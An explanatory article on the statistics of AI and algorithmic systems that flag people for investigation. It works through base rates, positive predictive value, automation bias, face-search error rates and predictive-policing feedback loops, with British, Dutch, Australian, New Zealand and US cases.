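# Base rates and automation bias when AI systems flag people for investigation

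## What a flagging system does and the terms for its errors

Governments and police forces use software to pick people out of large populations for investigation. Tax authorities compare their records with those of other agencies and write to families whose details do not match. Benefits offices score applications for signs of fraud, and police cameras compare the faces of passers-by with photographs of wanted people. A flag is an output that singles out a person, a place or a claim for investigation. Most people the software screens have done nothing wrong, but because all these systems make errors, they flag some of these people anyway. Agencies usually respond that an official looks at every flag before anything happens. How well this protects people depends on how many wrong flags reach the official and whether the official can tell them from the right ones.

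Flagging systems range from a line of arithmetic to a large language model, but they follow much the same steps. An agency chooses a population to screen. Software applies a rule to each record or computes a score from it. The system flags cases that score above a threshold, and those cases go further. An official may then review the flag, and an investigation or a penalty follows.

*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes a flagging scheme from the data matching to its effects on families. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally lose the right to it if they move abroad. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, matched airline data against the list of claimants and used a simple threshold, flagging those who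 seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain, and dropped 12% of the matches as a result. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It then opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended each family's payments. Some of these people had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic and over the land border, so the flight data showed them leaving but not returning. By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of the suspended claims as eligible, or about 14,000 families, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

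### Identities, risks and discrepancies

The Child Benefit scheme searched for discrepancies between records. In an everyday example of this kind, a benefits office compares the earnings a claimant reported with the earnings the tax office has on record, and flags the claims where the two differ. The discrepancy is usually real, but the software cannot determine whether the reason is a lie, a late form, an employer's mistake or two offices counting over different periods.

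A face search matches an identity instead. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, describes how it works. Software trained by machine learning finds the face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template and compares that template with stored ones. Each comparison yields a similarity score, which measures how closely the two templates match. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the faces belong to the same person. The stored images form a gallery. In live facial recognition, where cameras scan passers-by, the gallery is called a watchlist, and officers nearby receive an alert when a score passes the threshold. Retrospective facial recognition starts from an image of a past event, such as a still from a security camera, and compares it with a gallery. For British police this is often the Police National Database, which has over 16.5 million facial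 records. The software returns a list of the most similar images, even if the person in the original image is not in the gallery, and an operator then checks the list.

Risk scoring is harder to check than either, because a score is an estimate of likelihood rather than a claim about a particular fact. New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests with a machine learning model trained on the outcomes of earlier ones. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. An investigator can at least try to find out whether a request is fraudulent, but scores for future offending concern something that has not happened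 yet. In 2017 the police in Durham, in northern England, began using a tool called HART, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Nobody could know at the time whether a "high" was correct, and if the police detained the suspect because of it, they might never find out.

### Counting the errors

A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one, which gives four possible outcomes. The table gives invented but plausible numbers for 1,000 people, 20 of whom the system is meant to find. "Innocent" means only that a person is not someone the system is meant to find.

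| | Real cases | Innocent people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 (correct flags) | 49 (false positives) | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 (false negative) | 931 (correctly left alone) | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four terms come straight out of it:

- The base rate is the share of the screened population that really is what the system looks for: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags: 19 of 20, or 95%.
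- The false positive rate is the share of innocent people screened whom the system flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct: 19 of 68, or 28%.

Much of the public argument about these systems confuses the false positive rate with the PPV, taking a false positive rate of 5% to mean that 5% of the flags are wrong. In the table, the system flags 5% of the 980 innocent people, but those 49 people make up 72% of the 68 who receive a letter from the agency.

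Suppose the agency describes its system as "95% accurate". This is true, because the system correctly flagged 19 of the 1,000 people and correctly left 931 alone, for a total of 950. But nearly all of those 950 are people who had done nothing and were not flagged, so the figure doesn't show whether a particular flag is likely to be right. Software that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. At this base rate, no system with 95% accuracy can have a good PPV. It makes 50 errors per 1,000 people. At best, it would catch all 20 real cases and all 50 errors would be false positives, so only 20 of its 70 flags would be correct.

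The same software would have a much higher PPV if the base rate were higher. If 200 of the 1,000 people were real cases, a sensitivity of 95% would produce 190 correct flags and a false positive rate of 5% would produce 40 wrong ones, for a PPV of 83%. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the PPV for any base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate.

PPV can still be high at a low base rate if the false positive rate is low enough. London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 for live facial recognition in 2024–25, and POST reports that 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were true. That is a PPV of 99.5%, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%. The confirmed share was much lower for Child Benefit. The National Audit Office estimated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated in the first rollout as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. For face searches,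 the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match.

Agencies do not always publish the PPV. The fairness assessment of the advances model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), defines it under the name "true discovery rate" but gives it only in relative terms. The model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent advances as a random sample. If 2 in 100 requests in the sample were fraudulent, about 6 in 100 flags would be correct, and if 20 were, 58 would be. The assessment also shows that the PPV can vary within one population. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP decided to retrain the model.

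False negatives are harder to count than false positives because agencies usually don't investigate cases that weren't flagged. The Metropolitan Police has a record of its ten false alerts, but not of the wanted people who walked past its cameras unrecognised. An agency can estimate both the base rate and how many cases it misses by investigating a random audit sample in the same way as flagged cases. DWP does something close to this when it sends randomly chosen low-risk requests to its staff.

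### The official who checks the flag

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied it with simulated cockpit tasks. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, she separates two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, sometimes despite instruments that contradict it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no prompt. In a benefits office, a caseworker makes a commission error by stopping a payment because of a mistaken flag, and an omission error by approving a fraudulent claim because nothing flagged it.

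These human errors are distinct from the software's false positives and false negatives in the table. A false positive that a caseworker spots takes up some staff time and may cause a delay. DWP puts the median delay at one day for advances that the model flagged and an employee then approved. A false positive does its full damage only when the official accepts it, or when the penalty comes before the review, as it did with Child Benefit.

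Even careful, experienced officials go along with flags. According to a review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. The EU's data protection authority, the EDPS, gives some reasons in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Operators credit the system with expertise that they lack, and they fear the consequences of overruling a recommendation that later proves correct. In Durham, officers still made the decision on each suspect, but they frequently followed HART. In the EDPS's view, an official who accepts an output mainly because a system produced it has turned the decision into an automated one.

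The paperwork can have the same effect. New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), uses a large language model to find injured people whose weekly payments it might stop. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, reported from internal documents that the trial's instructions for staff who passed a flagged claim to a clinical adviser included the words "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury". This wording presupposes that the incapacity is unrelated to the injury. The adviser was asked, more neutrally, whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the injury.

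DWP has tried to prevent automation bias by hiding the flags from its employees. They receive flagged requests mixed with randomly chosen ones, see no risk rating, and are not told that a model made the referral. This matters for the statistics as well as for the claimants, because DWP counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses the advance. If employees could see the flags and tended to agree with them, DWP would record some wrong flags as correct, and the measured PPV would rise without any improvement in the model. An independent check needs corroboration, which is evidence against a person that does not derive from the flag.

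Wrong flags and officials' deference to flags would each be tolerable without the other. If officials judged each case afresh, wrong flags would mostly waste their time. If flags were nearly always right, deferring to them would seldom hurt anyone. But even a small chance of wrongly flagging any one person produces many wrong flags across a large population, and the officials who should catch these errors are influenced by the flags.

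Four cases show how flagging systems have worked in practice. In the United States, police departments adopted predictive policing, software that uses past police records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple rule. It spread a year's income evenly over fortnights and demanded money back from welfare recipients whose reports did not match the average. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, some of them after a machine learning model had selected their applications for checking. Police in several countries have arrested the wrong person after a face search, including an Asian man in Britain in January 2026 whose arrest POST links to retrospective facial recognition.

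### Where public bodies use these systems now

OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed use AI in at least one area of government. The survey did not include Germany or the United States. Only 14 of the 36 require a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 audit systems afterwards. These figures cover AI used for any purpose, including chatbots and procurement, but OECD (2025) lists fraud detection among the common uses of AI in social protection.

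The use of flagging systems is growing in British benefits and policing. In October 2025 DWP had one machine learning model in operation and four more in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). A year later it was testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition in March 2026. After an £11 million investment to triple the number of camera vans, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a specific law on the technology and an independent watchdog.

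US states are under financial pressure to reduce errors in food stamp payments. Under a new federal law, most states that make errors in at least 6% of these payments will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits, and the national error rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags possible problems in food stamp cases. It adds that the payment errors include underpayments and are largely unintentional. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on systems it describes as untested.

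New Zealand's ACC did run a trial first, and its results illustrate PPV in practice. The tool uses Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024, to read medical notes, correspondence and transcripts of conversations with case managers. Bradley reports that the first version wrongly flagged roughly 80% of claims for possible suspension, as staff found when they checked them. ACC rewrote the prompts twice. With the tool, clinical advisers recommended suspension in 23.5% of the claims reviewed, up from about 15% when staff chose the claims themselves. In *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026), ACC says that humans still make all of its decisions and that it is not using the tool to cut costs. The tool has flagged more than 2,100 claims since its full launch in June 2026, but ACC has given no breakdown of how those reviews ended.

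## Calculating how many innocent people will be flagged

Before switching on a system, an agency can estimate how many innocent people it will flag. The agency needs the population size, the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. The calculation is simple, but the base rate is often a guess, and a wrong guess can greatly change the result.

### Bayes' rule from counts

Suppose a benefits office screens 1,000,000 claimants and 2% of them are committing fraud. Its software has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The software flags 16,000 of the 20,000 fraudsters and misses 4,000. It also flags 5% of the 980,000 honest claimants, which is 49,000 people. Investigators receive 65,000 flags, of which 16,000 are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 25%.

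The number of correct flags is the population times the base rate times the sensitivity. The number of false flags is the population times the innocent share times the false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the PPV, and the size of the population cancels out. What remains is Bayes' rule:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

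The rule also has an odds form, which is easier to use when evidence accumulates. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives both:

odds after the flag = (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate) × odds before the flag

Odds compare the number of real cases with the number of innocent people. A base rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Dividing 80% by 5% gives a likelihood ratio of 16, which means the software is 16 times as likely to flag a fraudster as an honest claimant. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 49 by 16 gives 16 to 49, which is 16 correct flags in every 65, or 25% again.

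Now suppose only 0.1% of the claimants are committing fraud. The same software flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudsters and 49,950 honest people, so the PPV drops to 1.6%. The number of false flags has hardly changed, but there are now about 62 for every correct one.

To reach a PPV of 90%, the office can have only one false flag for every nine correct ones. At a base rate of 2%, 16,000 correct flags allow 1,778 false ones among 980,000 honest claimants, a false positive rate of 0.18%, or about 1 in 550. At a base rate of 0.1%, 800 correct flags allow only 89 false ones, or about 1 honest claimant in 11,000. To meet that limit, the software would have to cut its false flags by a factor of 560 without missing any more fraud.

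iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project, tried to detect lies told by travellers at borders. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) calculates the effect of such a test using a sensitivity of 73.66% and a false positive rate of 24.45%. At those rates, a flag only triples the odds that a traveller is lying. If 5% of travellers lie, about 14% of the flags are correct.

### Searching for one face among millions

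A face search compares one image with every image in the gallery, so errors add up within a single search. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the Police National Database software, British police can search about 19 million custody images and run around 25,000 searches a month. At an illustrative error rate of one false match per 10 million comparisons between different people, a search for someone who is not in the gallery would produce 1.9 false candidates on average.

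The chance of getting at least one is the FPIR. The search comes back empty only if all 19 million comparisons stay below the threshold, which leads to the formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards agency that tests face recognition software:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^(gallery size)

With these numbers, the FPIR is 85%. A common shortcut is to multiply the false match rate by the gallery size, but this works only when the result is well below 1. Here the result is 1.9, which is an average number of candidates and cannot be a probability.

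The formula assumes that the chance of error in each comparison stays the same as the gallery grows. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) supports this with tests on galleries of 1,000 and 10,000 people, in which the error rates per comparison did not change systematically. But some search software adjusts its scores to keep the FPIR constant at any gallery size. NIST warns that the FPIR of these products can be measured only by running full searches.

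The 85% figure also assumes that the comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, but neither is true in a real gallery. One man may have six custody photographs, and an innocent person who resembles him in one will probably match several. False match rates also differ between demographic groups. Suppose the rate is 1 in 50 million for half of the people police search for and 9 in 50 million for the other half. The average would still be 1.9 false candidates per search, but 32% of searches in the low-rate half and 97% in the high-rate half would return at least one. The overall figure would be 64% instead of 85%.

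### Whether the culprit is in the gallery

In the Home Office's tests, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches when the true match was in the gallery. A detective with a still from a shop camera doesn't know whether the thief's photo is in the gallery, because the thief may never have been arrested.

Suppose that when the culprit is in the gallery, the software finds them 99% of the time, and that each search also returns the 1.9 false candidates calculated above. If every culprit is in the gallery, 100 searches produce 99 correct candidates and 190 false ones, so 34% of the candidates are correct. If only half of the culprits are in the gallery, the share falls to 21%. If none are, the share is zero, yet the search results could look the same. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, states that when the person is not in the gallery, software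 that always returns a list of candidates has a false alarm rate of 100%.

Researchers have looked for ways to tell whether the person being searched for is in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) trains a classifier on where the top-ranked person's other photographs come in the results. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, ran each search through ten versions of one face matcher, each trained from a different random starting point. They treated the person being searched for as being in the gallery if all ten versions ranked the same person first. With clear photographs and a gallery of 12,926 men, the ten versions agreed for 99.9% of the men who were in the gallery and for 5.7% of those who were not.

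This is a good test, with a likelihood ratio of about 17.5, but interpreting its result still requires a base rate. If half of all searches are for people in the gallery, agreement means a 95% chance that the person is there. If only one search in 20 is, the chance falls to about 48%.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance of guilt

Some face search software displays its similarity score as a percentage, such as the "93% match" that preceded the wrongful arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida. The score measures how similar two face images are, but it is easily misread as a 93% chance that the police have the right person.

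A similarity score of 93% is not a probability. Even if it meant that only 7% of innocent people would score so high, it would not follow that a person who matches has a 7% chance of being innocent. In a gallery of 19 million images, 7% is 1.33 million. Confusing the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. With a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, a prosecutor might tell a jury that there is only a 1 in 10 million chance that the defendant is innocent, but a search of the gallery would be expected to turn up about two innocent people who match equally well.

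Statisticians have argued for over two decades about whether finding a suspect by searching a DNA database weakens the evidence. How much it does in practice depends on the expected number of false matches, which is the gallery size multiplied by the false match rate. Pollanen takes a chance match probability of 1 in a trillion and a database of a million people, which gives an expected one-millionth of a false match per search, so the search barely weakens the evidence. The face search has an expected 1.9 false matches, so a match can't identify the culprit without other evidence.

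### What corroboration adds

In the face search where half of the culprits are in the gallery, the odds that a candidate is the right person are 49.5 to 190, or about 0.26. If the candidate's phone was near the scene, and this would be true of 90% of culprits but only 1% of innocent candidates, the likelihood ratio is 90. Multiplying the odds by 90 gives about 23 to 1, which raises the probability from 21% to 96%.

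The multiplication is valid only if the 1% applies to the innocent people the software selects. It probably does for phone records and a national gallery, since looking like the thief doesn't make an innocent person more likely to have been near the theft. It would not if the police had searched only photographs of people who live on the street where the theft happened.

Eyewitnesses are a much worse source of corroboration, because they judge the same resemblance that the software used. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 104 students studied photographs of a man and then looked for him in a lineup of six pictures. When the lineup included him, 54.9% picked him. In other lineups, the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike that face recognition software found in a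 gallery. When the gallery held 500 images, 8.2% picked the lookalike, compared with 20.2% when it held 24,000.

Dividing 54.9% by these figures gives the factor by which an identification multiplies the odds, which is 6.7 if the suspect came from the small gallery but only 2.7 if he came from the large one. For the candidate who started at 21%, a witness's identification would raise the probability to about 64% with the small gallery and 41% with the large one, while the phone record would raise it to 96%.

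The ratios are rough because the experiment used eight faces, all of Black men, and different students saw the true man and the lookalikes from the largest gallery. But police galleries are far larger than 24,000 images. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered about 49 million images, and Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger at that scale. A law that took effect in Indiana in 2026 bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect they identified with facial recognition unless they have other evidence.

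### Estimating an unknown base rate

All of these calculations require a base rate, which agencies seldom know. The most direct way to estimate it is to audit a random sample. If investigators thoroughly check 1,000 randomly chosen claims and find 20 frauds, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. For the benefits software above, that gives a PPV between 16% and 34%, which is precise enough to rule out suspending everyone who is flagged. Measuring rarer fraud takes much larger samples. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no fraud 37% of the time.

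An agency could also work backwards from the number of flags. If the software flags 6.5% of claimants and its false positive rate is 5%, the extra 1.5 points must come from fraud:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If a system flags 6.5% of people, with a sensitivity of 80% and an estimated false positive rate of 5%, the implied base rate is 2%. But if the false positive rate is really 6%, the same flags imply a base rate of only 0.7%. Estimating the base rate this way takes little work, but a small error in the false positive rate can cause a large error in the result.

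Police lineups offer a third way, because each contains several people whom the police know to be innocent. In a fair lineup, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as any one of these fillers, so the extra identifications of suspects indicate how many are guilty. Researchers who applied a statistical model of this kind to robbery lineups in Houston estimated that about 35% contained the culprit. In *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020) checked the model against 10,137 identification decisions from experiments where it was known whether the suspect was guilty. The model worked well for fair lineups but failed when innocent suspects stood out from the fillers. An innocent lookalike found by searching a large gallery of faces stands out in this way, so the model can't be trusted for lineups that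 began with a face search.

The base rate matters even when the witness is good. Cohen and colleagues describe a witness who would pick a guilty suspect 46% of the time and an innocent one 3% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 15.3. If the odds of guilt were 0.01 before the lineup, they are only 0.15 after the witness picks the suspect, or a probability of about 13%.

### Screening the same people again

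Benefits offices often screen the same claimants every month or every year, and the PPV changes from one round to the next. Suppose investigators remove all 16,000 fraudsters whom the software flagged in the first example. The next round covers 984,000 people, of whom only 4,000 are committing fraud. If the software's errors in each round are independent of those in the last, it correctly flags 3,200 people and wrongly flags 49,000, and the PPV falls from 25% to 6%. *On the Formalism of The Screening Paradox* (2020) describes the same effect in medicine, where treating the patients found by a screening test makes the disease rarer and later positive results less reliable.

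If the system's errors are independent from month to month, false flags also reach more people over time. An honest claimant with a 5% chance of a false flag each month has a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

In practice, many errors recur because whatever caused them is still in the records. The families who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by land would look absent again after their next holiday. If every error recurred, the second round would flag the same 49,000 honest people, miss the same 4,000 fraudsters and find nobody new. New fraud would raise the PPV again, but probably not to its first-round level.

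Testing only the flagged people a second time has the opposite effect. *Bayesian Updating and Sequential Testing* (2020) covers this method, which doctors call sequential testing. If the benefits office had a second test, equally accurate and independent of the software, it would confirm 12,800 of the 16,000 correct flags and only 2,450 of the 49,000 false ones. The PPV would rise to 84%, but the office would miss 7,200 fraudsters instead of 4,000. Running the same software on the same records again would not help.

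### Strict thresholds and missed cases

Critics of mass screening often argue that low base rates make it useless. Pollanen makes a strong version of this argument, that beyond a certain scale no threshold can prevent failure. His main example is a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, such as having been near the scene of a crime. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. In a city of a million innocent people, it flags about 226, because a typical innocent person matches five indicators by chance and any 15 are enough for a flag. A flag can wrongly look like proof of guilt because the chance of an innocent person matching 15 particular indicators is only about 3 in 10^35.

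A stricter threshold solves this particular problem. If the system required 20 matches instead of 15, the expected number of false flags across the city would fall from 226 to about 0.35. In Pollanen's own model, the PPV approaches 100% as the threshold rises. His conclusion about failure depends on a demanding definition, which counts a single false alert anywhere as a failure, and on agencies continuing to add data without raising the threshold to match.

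Pollanen's warnings about the assumptions are more persuasive. Real indicators are correlated. For example, a night-shift worker may pass many crime scenes on the same commute. As a result, more innocent people match many indicators than the calculation suggests. The authorities also hold more data on some people than on others. In another of his examples, residents of one neighbourhood are four times as likely as those of another to match each indicator, and receive 23 times as many false flags.

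A stricter threshold misses more cases. The table uses the earlier example of a million claimants with a 2% base rate and assumes that the scores of fraudsters and of honest claimants each follow a bell curve.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Correct flags | False flags | PPV | Fraudsters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% | 4,000 |
| 0.5% | 46% | 9,200 | 4,900 | 65% | 10,800 |
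| 0.02% | 15% | 3,000 | 196 | 94% | 17,000 |

An office using the strictest of these thresholds would wrongly flag fewer than 200 people and still catch 3,000 fraudsters, which is a useful result. But at a base rate of 0.1%, the same threshold would give a PPV of only 43%. To reach 90%, the office would have to raise the threshold until the software found about 16 of the 1,000 fraudsters. The critics' objection therefore holds for very rare offences, unless the software is exceptionally good, but not for moderately rare ones.

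A threshold can also become stricter in effect without anyone changing it. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold using clear photographs, then blurred the images or reduced their resolution. The system still rejected nearly everyone who was not in the gallery, but when the images were badly degraded, it recognised fewer than 2% of the people who were in it. Police who counted only false alerts would think such a system was working well.

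Many agencies set the threshold by how many cases their investigators can handle. An office with staff for 10,000 investigations a year flags the 10,000 highest scores. This keeps the workload steady, but the office flags 10,000 people however little fraud there is. Suppose 6,000 of the flags are correct, and then the amount of fraud halves. The old threshold would now produce about 3,000 correct flags and 4,000 false ones. To keep its investigators busy, the office would have to lower the threshold and add about 3,000 weaker cases.

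Face searches can have the same problem. Grother notes that some systems return only candidates who score above a threshold, while others return a fixed number, such as eight, whatever their scores. If each person has one photograph in the gallery, at least seven of the eight must be wrong. In the Robert Williams case, the list had 243 candidates, and the examiner chose the ninth.

### When a low PPV is acceptable

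A PPV of 25% means three false flags for every correct one. Flagging people is then worthwhile only if the benefit of finding one fraudster outweighs the harm to three honest claimants plus the cost of the checks. At a PPV of 1.6%, the benefit has to outweigh the harm to 62 honest claimants plus the cost of the checks.

The harm from a false flag depends mostly on what the agency does next. If an employee spends ten minutes looking at payroll records the agency already holds, the 49,000 false flags in the first example take about 8,200 hours of staff time, and the claimants may never notice. If the agency suspends payments for three weeks while it investigates, honest households go without a total of 147,000 weeks of benefits. When HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, its Child Benefit scheme went from something like the first case to something like the second, though the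 flight data was no less accurate than before.

For the same reason, a face search whose candidates are correct 21% of the time can be a good way to start an investigation, even though it is far too unreliable to justify an arrest. A detective can check whether a candidate was in prison or abroad on the day of the crime without disturbing anyone. Cohen and colleagues use a 51% probability of guilt to represent probable cause, the standard for an arrest in the United States, and 95% to represent proof beyond reasonable doubt. A 21% probability is well below both. The Home Office says that British police treat search results as intelligence rather than evidence, and must always look for corroboration before acting on a match.

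## Choosing what the system predicts: the record of predictive policing

The calculations above assume that someone can eventually find out which flags were correct. For crime forecasts this is often impossible, because nobody has a complete list of the crimes in a city. The police have reports from victims, notes of what officers saw, and records of stops and arrests. Software trained on these records forecasts future records, which can differ greatly from future crime.

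A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one an agency cares about. Police records are a better proxy for some crimes than for others. Car owners usually report thefts, if only for the insurance, but drug users do not report themselves, so drug records mostly reflect where officers looked. Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018) gives an example from New York, where police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003. Between those years, they began to enforce the law strictly against minor offences and moved their attention from transit and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. In the data used to train a model on those arrests, the new strategy would have looked like a sharp rise in marijuana use.

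Victims' reports are also incomplete. Isaac cites survey research in which victims had told the police about only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Non-white victims were less likely to report than white victims.

### Forecasting places and forecasting people

Place-based systems flag small areas for extra patrols, while person-based systems flag individuals. In a 2014 survey cited in Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38% of American police departments said they already used predictive policing, and 70% expected to adopt it within two to five years.

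The best-known place-based software came from PredPol, a company that changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. It used a statistical model borrowed from the study of earthquakes. Every part of a city has a background level of crime, and each new crime raises the risk nearby for a while, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into squares 150 metres across and calculate a rate for each:

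crime rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary immediately adds 0.02, which triples the rate to 0.03. The rate falls to about 0.02 after a week and is almost back to 0.01 after a month. The software used no information about individuals. It estimated these quantities from the past year's crime reports and gave officers a map of the 20 highest-scoring squares, or boxes, for each shift.

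In 2013, Chicago police piloted the first version of the Strategic Subject List, which flagged people using an estimate of their risk of being murdered (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016, *Predictions put into practice*). The estimate was based on how many people arrested with that person were later murdered, and how many people arrested with one of those fellow arrestees were later murdered, with more weight given to recent arrests. Senior officers reviewed the scores and put 426 people on the list.

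The model predicted who would be a victim, but the police treated the people on the list as "persons of interest" and left local commanders to decide what to do about them. Later versions predicted whether someone would be "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. That made the prediction even harder to act on, because someone likely to be shot needs different help from someone likely to shoot another person.

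### How forecasts can feed on themselves

When police act on a forecast, they also change the records that will train the next one. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime, but the records show 60 past offences in North and 40 in South because police used to patrol North more. A single patrol goes to whichever district has more recorded offences, and it would find 10 offences a month in either one.

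In the first month the patrol goes to North, where recorded offences rise to 70, while South's stay at 40. The gap has grown, so the patrol returns to North the next month. After a year the records show 180 offences in North and still 40 in South, and North's share has risen from 60% to 82%. There was just as much crime in South, but no officer was there to record it. If South had started with the higher count, it would now look like the dangerous district.

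Dividing patrol time in proportion to the records would stop this runaway growth, but it wouldn't correct the original error. North would get 60% of the patrols, which would find 60% of the new offences, so North would get 60% of the patrols again.

Victims' reports weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where police patrol. Suppose residents of each district also report 20 offences a month. If the patrol stays in North, that district adds 30 records a month and South adds 20, so North's share settles at 60% instead of climbing towards 100%. With 90 reports a month from each district, it would settle at about 53%, close to its true share of 50%.

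Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a more general version of this result. In their model, the chance that a patrol goes to a district equals that district's share of the records. If the districts have equal crime and the software learns only from what patrols discover, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If patrols have a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols.

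They also ran the model with estimates of drug use in two Oakland districts. Matching patrols to those estimates would send 56.7% of them to the district with more drug use. When the model used only offences discovered by patrols, that share rose to 100%. With equal weight on discoveries and residents' reports, their formula gives about 60%, a much smaller error. But this assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. If they don't, their reports introduce a bias that the patrols didn't cause.

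Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require changing the software. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, the agency discards 90% of the offences that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct split. An agency could also send some patrols to randomly chosen places, which would serve the same purpose as a random audit sample.

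### The Oakland simulation and its critics

The best-known evidence of bias in place forecasts comes from a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016). *To predict and serve?* compares police records with estimated drug use in Oakland, California. The estimates combine a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

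They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. To test for feedback, they added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm would have sent police. Its forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places it had already flagged.

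PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights data group where Lum worked, Lum replied that the study needed a crime with an independent measure, and that any model trained on uneven records would have the same problem. Isaac adds that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crimes among the company's predictions in emails to the San Francisco police. Still, the software mainly forecast burglary, vehicle theft and robbery, which victims usually report to the police. The Oakland result shows how badly drug records can skew a model's predictions, but it probably overstates the feedback loop in a system that forecasts burglary.

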